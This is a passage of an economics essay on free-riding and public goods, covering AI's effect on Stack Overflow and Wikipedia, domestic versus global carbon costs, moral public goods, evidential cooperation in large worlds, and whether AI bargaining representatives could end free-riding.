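Reputation can motivate people to do humble work if others will see it. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, lets users build a reputation by giving good answers. In this way it acquired a free archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The people asking also had a private motive, since they wanted help with their own problems. Others with the same problem could read the exchange later, so the public good was largely a by-product of self-interest.

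AI has taken away much of the reason to ask questions in public. According to Stack Overflow's own database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted 1.34 million questions in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the peak month of March 2014.

Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many users complained of hostile moderation. The best evidence that AI sped up the decline is a comparison with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) recounts that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

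The missing questions would matter less if the archive already answered them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release and made up about 7% three years after it. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists.

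However, these are shares of a shrinking total. If the whole site followed the pattern for Python, users posted about 16,700 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025, a fall of almost 90%. The number of easy questions fell even more sharply.

The people best able to answer questions online are posting fewer answers. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. Habitual answerers, about 2% of users, posted fewer answers. Habitual askers posted more answers, which read more like AI text than their earlier ones, and the people asking accepted a smaller share of them.

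*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* suggests a less gloomy reading. Programmers may be reasoning through as many problems as ever, but in private chats and company wikis, so the commons may be moving rather than shrinking. Even if the knowledge still exists, it is less of a public good because, as Kim and colleagues note, a private exchange with an AI leaves no archive that others can search. Knowledge that was open to everyone has become closer to a club good, since the company that runs the AI may be able to learn from the exchange and sell a better model, while a rival or a hobbyist cannot.

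AI companies are among the losers, because they trained their models on these archives and still need new material. Each of them would gain if programmers went back to answering questions in public, but a company that steered its users back to a public forum would bear the cost alone while its competitors shared the benefit. Some private payment does take place, such as OpenAI's 2024 deal with Stack Overflow to use its content. Such a deal can pay for an existing archive without giving anyone a reason to add to it.

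Wikipedia has fared better so far. Computing reported in *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025) that human page views between March and August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, cites an outside estimate that visits fell 23% from 2022 to 2025, but the article's writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause.

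Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how much AI search summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia. In May 2024 Google began showing these summaries above its search results to all US users, but not yet in Germany or France. They compared search-engine visits to about 500,000 English articles with those to the German versions and, separately, the French versions. English visits fell by about 5% relative to each, or roughly 100 million a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who saw the summaries was probably larger.

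The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. That has not clearly happened. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, studied edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and found little evidence that AI had changed the long-run trends. One worrying trend, which began before ChatGPT, is that a shrinking core of editors does more and more of the work of running the site.

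The two sites may differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. A programmer who gets an answer from an AI no longer needs to post the question. Someone who edits an encyclopaedia usually knows the material already and wants to share it, and chatbots don't remove that motive. If so, AI most threatens the public goods that people create as a by-product of solving their own problems.

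AI can also add to shared knowledge. On Korean Wikipedia, editors used a language model tool called WikiVault to expand existing articles. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) compares these with similar articles that nobody had expanded this way. Four weeks after the edit, the expanded articles had grown to 2.6 times their earlier length relative to the others, and their page views had about doubled, though with a wide margin of error. Length and popularity don't show that the new text was correct. English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block text from language models. When text is easy to produce, everyone needs it checked but few people want to do the checking, so the work falls on the same shrinking core of editors.

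AI has made Wikipedia slightly rivalrous. Any number of people can read the same article, but the servers that deliver it have limited capacity. Bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, and the companies that send them use up capacity that donors paid for.

### A tonne of carbon, to the world and to one country

The *social cost of carbon* is the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to everyone, now and in the future, with later damage discounted. The *domestic cost of carbon* is the part that falls on one country. A government that cares only about its own citizens will cut a tonne of emissions only if doing so costs less than the domestic figure.

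On conventional estimates, few governments would cut emissions much. The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* gives round numbers for the US climate law of 2022. Avoiding a tonne of emissions costs Americans about $80 and saves the world $200, but only about $40 of that benefit goes to Americans. The net effect is a $120 gain for the world as a whole and a $40 loss for the United States.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that these estimates are far too low. Most earlier studies measure how a country's output changes when that country is unusually warm. The statistical method in those studies removes anything that affects all countries in the same year, including the effects of a warmer planet. Bilal and Känzig study those shared effects directly by tracking world output for up to ten years after unexpected changes in the global average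 temperature.

Their latest version, from January 2026, finds that 1°C of lasting warming lowers world GDP by more than 20%, while earlier work found 1% to 3%. A likely reason for the difference is that droughts, storms and heavy rain depend more on the oceans and the whole atmosphere than on one country's temperature. Four kinds of extreme weather account for about half of the effect. The estimated social cost of carbon is $1,207 a tonne, compared with $149 when the same model uses local temperature.

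If that is right, a large economy can gain by cutting emissions alone. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union. Those costs would justify each cutting over 80% of its emissions regardless of what others did.

Those domestic figures predate the 2026 revision. A November 2024 draft by Bilal and Känzig put the worldwide damage at $1,367, which would make the American share about 16.5%. Applying that share to the latest estimates gives a rough update.

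| Estimate | Damage to the world per tonne | Damage to the United States | Does an $80 cut pay for the US alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local temperature | $149 | $25 | No |
| Global temperature, low end of the 95% interval | $399 | $66 | No |
| Global temperature, central | $1,207 | $200 | Yes |
| Global temperature, high end of the 95% interval | $2,015 | $333 | Yes |

On these numbers, the United States breaks even if a tonne of emissions does about $484 of damage worldwide. That is well below the central estimate but within the margin of error, so the finding is less certain than the headline suggests.

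A damage estimate of $1,207 per tonne would not end free-riding even if it were certain. The United States would stop cutting emissions once the next tonne cost more than $200 to avoid, although the world would gain from cuts costing up to $1,207. A country that bears 1% of the damage would stop at about $12. The large owners would again make most of the cuts.

In one respect, though, voluntary effort works better for the climate than for existential security. In the earlier examples, one owner's spending on prevention left less risk for the next owner to remove, so others cut back. In Bilal and Känzig's model, a tonne of emissions does the same damage whatever path global temperature takes, so European cuts would give the United States no reason to do less. This follows partly from how they define the cost.

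The damage estimate itself faces serious objections. The effects of short swings in temperature may not predict those of decades of steady warming, since people can adapt to steady warming. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their method captures adaptation only imperfectly. Their model also implies that the world would be more than 20% richer today if it had not warmed between 1960 and 2019, which many readers will find hard to believe. Bilal and Känzig reply that the loss built up too slowly for anyone to notice in a single year.

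Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think that no study of this kind can succeed. The effect of temperature on output differs between countries and changes as they grow richer, and there is too little historical data to estimate all those differences. Astier et al. (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. If weather in one country can affect output in another, there are more unknowns than data points, so every method, including Bilal and Känzig's, has to assume some of the unknowns away.

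Curtin and Burgess also reran the analysis. They found the results sensitive to how they treated El Niño (the irregular warming of the Pacific), to adjustments for each decade, and to the years included, according to Pielke's *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* (2026), a hostile account of the whole field. Bilal and Känzig, however, report similar estimates when they leave out El Niño and when they use several different periods. Curtin and Burgess do not deny that emissions do harm or that some cuts are worth making.

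The argument for a country acting alone, rather than free-riding, depends on knowing how much of the climate damage falls at home. Estimating that share from global damage is the weakest step in the argument. The global method is strong because it treats the world as a unit, but as the EDHEC Climate Institute points out, it loses information about differences between places. Bilal and Känzig find that warm and poor countries seem to suffer more, though they describe these comparisons as noisy.

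When one country taxes carbon, it burns less oil and gas, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more (Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay, 2025). If this offset a fifth of each cut, the American gain would drop from $200 to $160 a tonne. A cut costing $80 a tonne would still be worth making unless more than 60% of it was offset.

Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make harms like these much easier to measure. Curtin and Burgess give a reason to doubt this, because they blame a shortage of data, not a lack of skill among analysts. AI might do more by making it cheaper to cut emissions. If avoiding a tonne cost $20 instead of $80, an owner that bore only 2% of the damage would gain by paying for it, based on Bilal and Känzig's central estimate. On the $149 estimate, an owner would still have to bear more than 13% of the damage to gain.

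## Goods that many owners want for moral reasons

A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it personally. Some of these goods will never affect the people who want them, such as an end to factory farming, or to extreme poverty in countries they will never visit. By contrast, a country that cuts its emissions gets part of the benefit itself, even if only a few percent. Moral public goods are also about as hard to exclude people from as any good can be, because nobody can charge you for the fact that a stranger is no longer hungry, whereas a harbour can charge ships for a nearby lighthouse.

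In *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI.) Friedman wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally whether he or someone else paid to relieve it. Everyone might therefore be willing to give if assured that everyone else would, but not otherwise.

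Many goods are partly ordinary public goods and partly moral ones. Existential security is an example, because people want to survive and many also want there to be future generations.

### The nobles and the peasants

Christiano named the idea in 2020 and gave the example of a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, so the nobles have about 90% of the income. Each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about the combined welfare of all the peasants. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their welfare.

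Suppose a society has 1,000 nobles. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. Each noble therefore values a dollar given to a peasant at a hundredth of a dollar kept, so no noble gives. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble still loses one dollar, but the peasants get $1,000, which the noble values at ten times the loss, so every noble prefers the tax.

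Christiano wrote that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax to none. This is true, but at 90% the gain to the peasants barely makes up for what each noble loses. The nobles would most prefer a rate of about 45%, which leaves the two groups with equal total incomes. Christiano also writes that their enthusiasm ends at about that point.

The nobles in Christiano's example would want the tax but not give alone across a wide range of generosity, though one reader suspected that he had picked a narrow case. They would start to give alone if they cared 100 times as much about the peasants, and would stop wanting any tax if they cared a tenth as much. The range spans a factor of a thousand, which is the number of nobles. In a country with many millions of taxpayers, it would span a factor of many millions.

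Christiano used the example to challenge the libertarian writer David Friedman's argument that if almost everyone favours feeding the hungry, politicians are unnecessary because someone kind will feed them anyway. In the kingdom, everyone with money favours feeding the hungry, but nobody does it.

### Does real giving look like this?

Wei Dai doubted that people see poverty relief as a public good, because governments put so little effort into agreeing to pay for it together, though they negotiate over pollution, infectious disease and arms control. Finnveden pointed out that rich countries have a target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. Dai answered that nothing enforces the target and that donors' average contribution had never passed 0.4%. Christiano thought that governments were no better at keeping their climate promises, and that weak agreements on aid are therefore poor evidence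 that people don't care.

If donors cared only about the result, large countries should give a larger fraction of their income, as the largest NATO members did for defence, because more of the result depends on them. But in 2018 the United States ranked 22nd of 29 donors, giving 0.17% of its national income in aid, while Norway, Sweden and Luxembourg gave around 0.9%. Finnveden noted that small countries tend to fill the top of any such list because there are more of them and each has a less varied population. That may explain Luxembourg's high rank, but not why the United States, the largest donor, gives so small a fraction.

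Christiano replied that this prediction follows from a theory he had been arguing against, that people give purely for the sake of the consequences. He thought people chip in for distant strangers much as they chip in for a local park, even though their own contribution makes too little difference to justify the cost. Dai proposed instead that people divide their money into budgets for different moral causes, and that the size of each budget depends mostly on what their community rewards. Someone who budgets this way would give no more to relieve poverty if doing so became ten times cheaper. Christiano accepted that people have such budgets, but thought the idea of a public good was still needed to explain why they talk about doing their part.

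The example shows that generous people can fail to fund something they all want. It is unclear how much of today's neglect of poverty this explains, because Dai's simpler explanation, that most people don't care very much, fits many of the same facts. Christiano himself agreed that Dai's explanation was most of the reason governments give less than a utilitarian would.

### A million galaxies

Forethought's essay sets the problem in a distant, very rich future where a million people each own a galaxy they will never visit. Each owner can use their galaxy for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. They value the private use 1,000 times as much as the shared one.

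If all of them choose the private use, each gets 1 unit of value. If all of them switch, each gets 1,000 units, because the shared good receives a million galaxies and each galaxy is worth a thousandth of a unit to every owner. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even those we would call very selfish. But an owner who keeps their own galaxy for private use while the others switch gets 1,000.999 units, so each owner still has an incentive to free-ride.

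A group gains from switching together if it has more than 1,000 members. With 1,001 members, each gains a net 0.001 units, while each of the other 998,999 owners gains 1.001 units and gives up nothing. This is why Forethought doubts that social norms would be enough. Social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and a community of 2,000 would only double its members' value when a thousandfold gain was available.

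The gain is unusually large for a trade between people with different values. Suppose one owner cares about pleasure and another about freedom. They could each run a society that is both pleasant and free, but even if it were nearly perfect by both standards, neither would get more than twice what they had before. To gain a hundredfold this way, owners would need to find something close to ideal for 100 value systems at once. Owners who share a minor aim can all produce the shared good, so they don't need to find such a combination.

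The example gives every owner the same share, but larger owners would have less reason to contribute. If one owner held 10,000 of the million galaxies, using them privately would be worth 10,000 units to it, while everyone switching completely to the shared good would be worth only 1,000. It would refuse any deal in which all owners gave up the same fraction of their holdings, as would any owner with more than a thousandth of the world. An owner's sacrifice grows with its holdings, while its interest in the shared good stays the same. With protection from catastrophe, larger owners had more reason to contribute because they had more to lose.

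### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought also gives a version with three kinds of good. *Basics*, such as food and shelter, matter a lot at first and then less and less. Private projects, such as the simulations, are worth the same per dollar however many an owner already has, and so is the shared good. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the person's spending on basics, y is their spending on private projects, and g is everybody's total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people.

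Each person spends the next dollar where it adds the most value. Once a person has spent x dollars on basics, one more adds 1/(2√x), while a dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025. These are equal when x is 400, so a person spends $400 on basics before spending on private projects. A dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so nobody acting alone buys any.

If all 10 billion people agree to match each other's contributions, each dollar a person gives leads to $10 billion of spending on the shared good. That spending is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to the person, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects. They therefore spend nothing on private projects and cut spending on basics to $100, where the marginal value of basics, 1/(2√x), rises to 0.05.

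| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought therefore argues for both spreading power widely and making sure that people can coordinate. In the table, spreading power widely achieves nothing on its own, and coordination is impossible if a single ruler holds all the power.

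Coordination now raises each person's utility only from 260 to 505, far less than the earlier thousandfold gain. The result also changes abruptly at 5 billion owners (0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹²). Under perfect coordination, the shared good gets nothing with 4.9 billion owners and 98% of the money with 5.1 billion. Forethought guesses that people might value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and possibly a few billion times. If the ratio is a few thousand, ten thousand equal owners would be enough for coordination to fund the shared good, but if it is a few billion, ownership would have to be close to equal among everyone alive today.

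### Other preferences, other results

The table is based on the assumption that owners never lose interest in their private projects. An owner whose private wants are soon satisfied behaves very differently.

Suppose that people get diminishing returns from both private spending x and the total G spent on the shared good, so that each has utility xᵃ + kGᵇ, with a and b between 0 and 1. Let B be the world's total resources and N the number of equal owners. In Forethought's analysis, spending on the shared good settles where

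M × a(B − G)ᵃ⁻¹ = kbGᵇ⁻¹

The left side measures how strongly private wants compete with the shared good for the next dollar. M is 1 for a single ruler. For N owners who don't coordinate, it is N¹⁻ᵃ, which is larger because each owner has less to spend and so has more urgent private wants. For N owners who do coordinate, it is N⁻ᵃ, because each dollar an owner gives brings N dollars to the shared good. The shared good gets more when M is smaller, so coordinated owners fund it the most, a single ruler comes second, and uncoordinated owners fund it the least.

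Total spending on a shared good can depend heavily on the shape of people's preferences. In an invented example, the world has 100 units of resources, which belong either to one ruler or to ten owners with equal shares. The table gives the total spent on the shared good in each case.

| What each owner maximizes | One ruler | Ten owners, no coordination | Ten owners who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
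| x + 0.2G (no diminishing returns) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| √x + √G | 50 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| ln x + ln G | 50 | 9.1 | 50 |
| ln x + ln (own gifts) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| x up to 1 unit, then nothing more from x; plus 0.05G | 99 | 90 | 90 |

Christiano's nobles belong in the third row because they have logarithmic welfare and care about the total that reaches the peasants. If one noble had the income of all 1,000, that noble would voluntarily give away 45% of it, the same share that the 1,000 nobles would choose as a tax.

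The fourth row is Dai's theory of budgets, in which owners spend a fixed fraction of their resources on good causes whatever those causes cost, so neither coordination nor the distribution of holdings changes the total they spend. Forethought considers this a fair description of people today, who rarely give more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they had thought. The theory also follows from imagining a person as two bargainers, one selfish and one moral, who split the budget between them.

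But Forethought adds in a footnote that people in this model care about their own spending on the good, not the total, so it is hardly a public good any more. That difference accounts for the whole gap between the third and fourth rows. Coordination can't help the owners in the fourth row because their gifts don't depend on anyone else's, and for the same reason they aren't tempted to free-ride.

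In the last row, a ruler gives more to the shared good than even coordinated owners do. Each owner spends one unit on its own wants before it gives anything, so ten owners spend ten units on themselves while a ruler spends only one. Coordination doesn't help because a unit given is worth only 0.5 to each owner, even when all ten match each other. If the 100 units belonged to 100 such owners and the shared good mattered a tenth as much to each, they would spend all 100 units on themselves.

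Small changes in the formula can greatly change how much a ruler gives. If the $100 trillion world had no private projects, a ruler would choose only between basics and the shared good. With square-root wants, the ruler would still give nothing, and wouldn't start giving until it had spent $10²² on itself. With logarithmic wants, it would keep $200 billion and give away the other $99.8 trillion.

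Forethought gives two main reasons to expect that wants without diminishing returns will dominate. Very rich people will soon satisfy their other wants, so they will spend most of their wealth on whatever they never tire of. And people who never tire of resources will take bigger risks to get them, for example by trading safe holdings near Earth for larger but less certain ones far away, so they may end up owning most resources. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to selfish wants as much as to moral ones. If owners tire of private luxuries but never tire of doing good, they will fund shared goods without coordination once they are rich enough. The free-rider problem is serious only if many owners would still want more resources for private use after they already had a galaxy.

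These comparisons don't make a good case for a single ruler, because they assume the ruler has the same values as everybody else. A ruler who did not care about the shared good would fund none of it, while a few thousand such people among a million owners would hardly affect its funding.

### What owners would agree on

The argument applies only if owners' values partly overlap. Owners who agreed completely would all spend everything on the same aims and have nothing to trade, and there would be no shared good to fund if their values had nothing in common.

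People seem to agree on a lot today, but that may not last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any goal. Owners of distant galaxies would already have the means to do what they like, so they would have to decide what to want for its own sake. They could disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy even if they all thought everyone should have enough to eat.

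Owners may also prefer to coordinate with people more like them. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of private projects at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01, and a unit of what everybody wants at 0.0001. One billion of the world's 10 billion people share the same nationalism. If they all match each other's giving, a unit given to the nation is worth 10 million to the nationalist. A unit given to the universal good, matched by the whole world, is worth only 1 million, so the nationalist joins the smaller group. Easier coordination might therefore move money from selfish projects to national, religious or ideological ones, but not to the goods everybody wants.

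In the galaxies example, the outcome is the same whether owners value the shared good a tenth or a thousandth as much as the private one, because they switch completely to the shared good in both cases. How much people care about their shared aims therefore matters less than what those aims are. People might all want to punish wrongdoers far too harshly. They might set aside vast regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as worth nothing, though many conservationists would disagree. Or they might fill the universe with happy humans when other kinds of mind could have flourished more. In the first two cases, Forethought would prefer that people failed to coordinate and spent the money on themselves. It expects such cases to be exceptions, because few people's values are directly opposed, and because if some things are objectively good, many people may care about them at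 least slightly.

A shared aim also makes owners easier to extort. Someone who wants to extort money from a million owners with unrelated private projects would have to find something that each of them hates, but if they all care about the same thing, one threat is enough. Forethought doubts that owners would end up worse off overall by their own standards, though it offers no model to support this. It concedes that people who mainly want to prevent terrible outcomes might lose, since they would bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

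Forethought favours taxation as a way to coordinate, because it finds that voluntary contracts often fail and worries that owners could even alter their own values to avoid paying. It also describes another way to coordinate that needs neither contracts nor a government.

### Cooperating with people one can never meet

Two copies of the same computer program play a prisoner's dilemma. They can't communicate, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. But they run the same code on the same problem, so if one cooperates, the other will too.

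Philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to cooperate. According to *causal decision theory*, you should judge an act by its effects. Your choice has no effect on the other copy, so you should defect. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should judge an act by how well you would expect things to go, given that you chose it. Cooperating is strong evidence that your copy cooperates too, so you should cooperate.

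*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combined this reasoning with the idea that the universe may be vast or infinite. If it is, there are probably many agents far beyond our reach who make decisions much as we do. Taking their values into account gives us evidence that they are taking ours into account. This idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

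Forethought thinks that ECL suits moral public goods especially well. Suppose an owner's choice is good evidence about the choices of 10 million distant agents. All of them want the same shared good, and 1,000 of them also want the same private good as the owner. If the owner spends a dollar on the private good, it can expect $1,000 of spending elsewhere that it values. If it spends the dollar on the shared good, it can expect $10 million. The multiplier is

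(correlated agents who share the moral aim) / (correlated agents who share the private aim)

which is 10,000 here. An owner who values the private good 1,000 times as much should therefore give. (A full calculation would weight each agent by how strongly its choice is correlated with the owner's.) Forethought suggests that the real multiplier could be over 10³⁰.

This would remove the temptation to free-ride, because an owner who decides to keep its money while others pay has evidence that the others have decided the same. It would also make the distribution of power on Earth much less important, because even a ruler who owned the whole planet, and so had no partners here, could have huge numbers of them elsewhere.

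All of this assumes that the universe is large enough to contain many similar agents, that owners care about what happens in places they can never affect, and that they accept evidential decision theory or something like it. Treutlein (2023) says in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory would also suffice.

The philosopher David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be a good sign rather than because it would do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the charge is questionable. They reply that only the worlds in which you perform an act are relevant to how well it would turn out for you, and that it is natural to ask how likely the other facts are in those worlds.

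An owner might also follow evidential decision theory without being convinced of it. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) argues that an altruist who leans towards causal decision theory should still usually follow evidential decision theory when the two conflict. If the evidential theory is right, the altruist's choice matters far more, because it is evidence about what many similar agents do. The argument works only if the stakes can be compared across the two theories. It is also meant for altruists, and most of the owners in these examples care mainly about themselves.

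A more practical objection is that the multiplier may be small. Treutlein shows that an agent gains nothing from ECL if it is certain that all the others are of its own type, with the same values and circumstances. In one example, with two types of agent and square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that another agent is of the other type. An owner who values the private good 1,000 times as much as the shared one would favor the shared good only if fewer than one in 1,000 of the correlated agents shared its private values. If half of them do, the multiplier is only 2.

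Owners whose decisions are correlated may also tend to share values. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that two agents' decisions are correlated only if they accept compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Even one person's decisions on two different days may not meet these conditions. Agents who do meet them are likely to have similar values too, and it would be very hard to find out what those with different values want. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, likewise thinks it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values.

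The objection is weakest when applied to the most selfish owners. Someone who wants only their own consumption shares that aim with nobody, since even a perfect copy would want the consumption for itself. The multiplier can then be very large however similar the correlated agents are, provided they share the moral aim. The case for a large multiplier is weaker for owners with private values that others could hold, such as a love of a particular culture or style of art. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how closely such values are tied to how an agent makes decisions, and therefore about how large the multiplier is.

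Agents who have never met must also choose the same thing to fund. Treutlein finds that a compromise among all the agents can be unstable because a smaller group would do better by leaving it. This is the nationalist's choice on a larger scale. An owner on Earth who rejects evidential reasoning can still free-ride on everything the others fund.

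## Whether cheap bargaining between AI representatives ends free-riding

The ten owners, who would each turn 10 units into 12 if they all paid for protection, could sign a contract that commits everyone to pay. People often fail to make deals that would benefit everyone involved, and the best-known explanation, from the economist Ronald Coase, is that deals take time and money to arrange. If AI makes deals much easier to arrange, free-riding might disappear even if nobody becomes less selfish.

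### The case for optimism

In one of Coase's examples, a steel mill's smoke harms a laundry. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) gives payoffs for this example, which are multiplied by 100 here. At full output, the mill earns 100 and the laundry nothing. At half output, the mill earns 75 and the laundry 50, for a total of 125. Even if the mill has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it 37.5 to halve its output, which leaves each 12.5 better off.

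Economists call the general claim the *Coase theorem*. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome. In practice they face *transaction costs*, the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and checking and enforcing a deal. According to Medema (2020), Coase did not intend to state a theorem, and most of his 1960 article is about the costs of coordination. Economists still disagree about what the theorem is, and some accept versions that others consider demonstrably false.

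The optimistic argument about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pollution and other harms to third parties persist, and public goods go unfunded, because the deals that would fix them cost too much to arrange.
2. AI representatives will make those deals very cheap.
3. Owners will therefore bargain until no further deal could make them all better off.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines a world where everyone has an AI representative that knows their preferences in detail and can bargain with millions of others at once. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) If your child has asthma, your representative quotes diesel trucks a high price to use your street, and each truck's representative pays it or finds another route. If a factory's owner wants to increase its emissions, the representatives of 10,000 residents form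 a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Krier hopes the same methods will eventually fund national public goods.

The second premise is plausible. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Goldstein and Salib supply the first premise when they call externalities, meaning costs and benefits to people outside a deal, "just bargaining failures". They borrow the phrase "Coasean singularity" for a world in which bargaining removes every inefficiency and the main remaining question is who starts with what. Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious, warning that the result may be inefficient even if everyone is right to use an agent, particularly when agents' choices affect outsiders or when some parties know things that others don't. Both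 conditions are usually present when people bargain over public goods.

Krier also leaves some jobs to the state. It must still prevent catastrophes such as the deliberate release of a pathogen, because someone who plans one "is not a market participant to be bargained with". It must also enforce the contracts that AI representatives make. This excludes only part of existential security from the argument. Stopping an attacker requires force, but vaccines, wastewater monitoring and asteroid defence mostly require money, and owners could in principle bargain over who provides it.

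### Who has to pay whom

Krier's truck example works well partly because of who holds the right. Suppose the fumes do 1 unit of harm to each of 20 households, and a detour costs the truck's owner 5. If the households have a right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least 20 to pass, so the owner takes the detour. If the owner has a right to use the street, the households have to raise 5 units to buy a detour worth 20 to them. None of them would pay that alone, and each would like the others to pay, so they face a free-rider problem even though their AI representatives can bargain just as easily as before.

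Krier writes that the bargaining works whichever rights people start with, but that the choice affects who ends up richer, and so what people can afford to bid. For public goods, the starting rights can also determine whether the deal happens at all. Giving the households the right doesn't solve the problem either. If the detour cost 50, the truck should pass, but its owner would need the consent of all 20 households, and each could hold out for more than its share.

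The beneficiaries of most global public goods are in the same position as the households without the right. A country may usually emit carbon dioxide, or decline to look for asteroids, without asking the people it puts at risk, so those who want the good have to organize the payment themselves.

### Staying out of the deal

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier writers had not taken the word "voluntary" seriously enough. If bargaining is voluntary, each owner first decides whether to take part, and only the participants then bargain with each other, even if the bargaining has no transaction costs and works perfectly.

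In the four-player game from the experiments, each owner has 20 units, and every unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each of the four. Owners who join the bargaining make whatever binding agreement is best for them as a group, and the others contribute nothing.

| Owners who join | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two or fewer | 20 | 20 |

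Two members would each get back only 0.8 units for every unit each contributed, so they agree to contribute nothing. Three members gain by contributing everything, so an owner who expects the other three to join does much better by staying out.

If all four owners behave alike and can't tell who will join, each joins with a probability of one half, by the same reasoning as in the asteroid example. An owner who joins gains 4 units if exactly two of the others join and loses 12 if all three do. At that probability, the first case is three times as likely as the second, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. At least three owners then join only 5 times in 16, and the good goes unfunded the rest of the time. With eight owners and the same multiplier, at least six have to join before the members gain anything, which happens about 5% of the time.

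There are better equilibria, including one in which three particular owners join, the fourth does not, and nobody wants to change their decision. Dixit and Olson find that outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, mention the natural objection that it is unclear why the players could not coordinate on a good outcome.

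Krier suggests that AI representatives could act on shared signals instead of guessing what others will do. In the example, a public lottery could pick the one owner who stays out. The other three would still want to join, since each gets 24 instead of 20. Before the draw, each owner would expect 29, which is much better than the 23 they expect when each decides alone, but still short of 32.

People also seem to do better than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially in larger groups. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate, so better communication probably doesn't explain why they joined. They may have joined out of the same willingness to cooperate that people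 show in ordinary public goods games. If so, an AI that strictly served its owner's interest might not show that willingness.

### Coming back to the table

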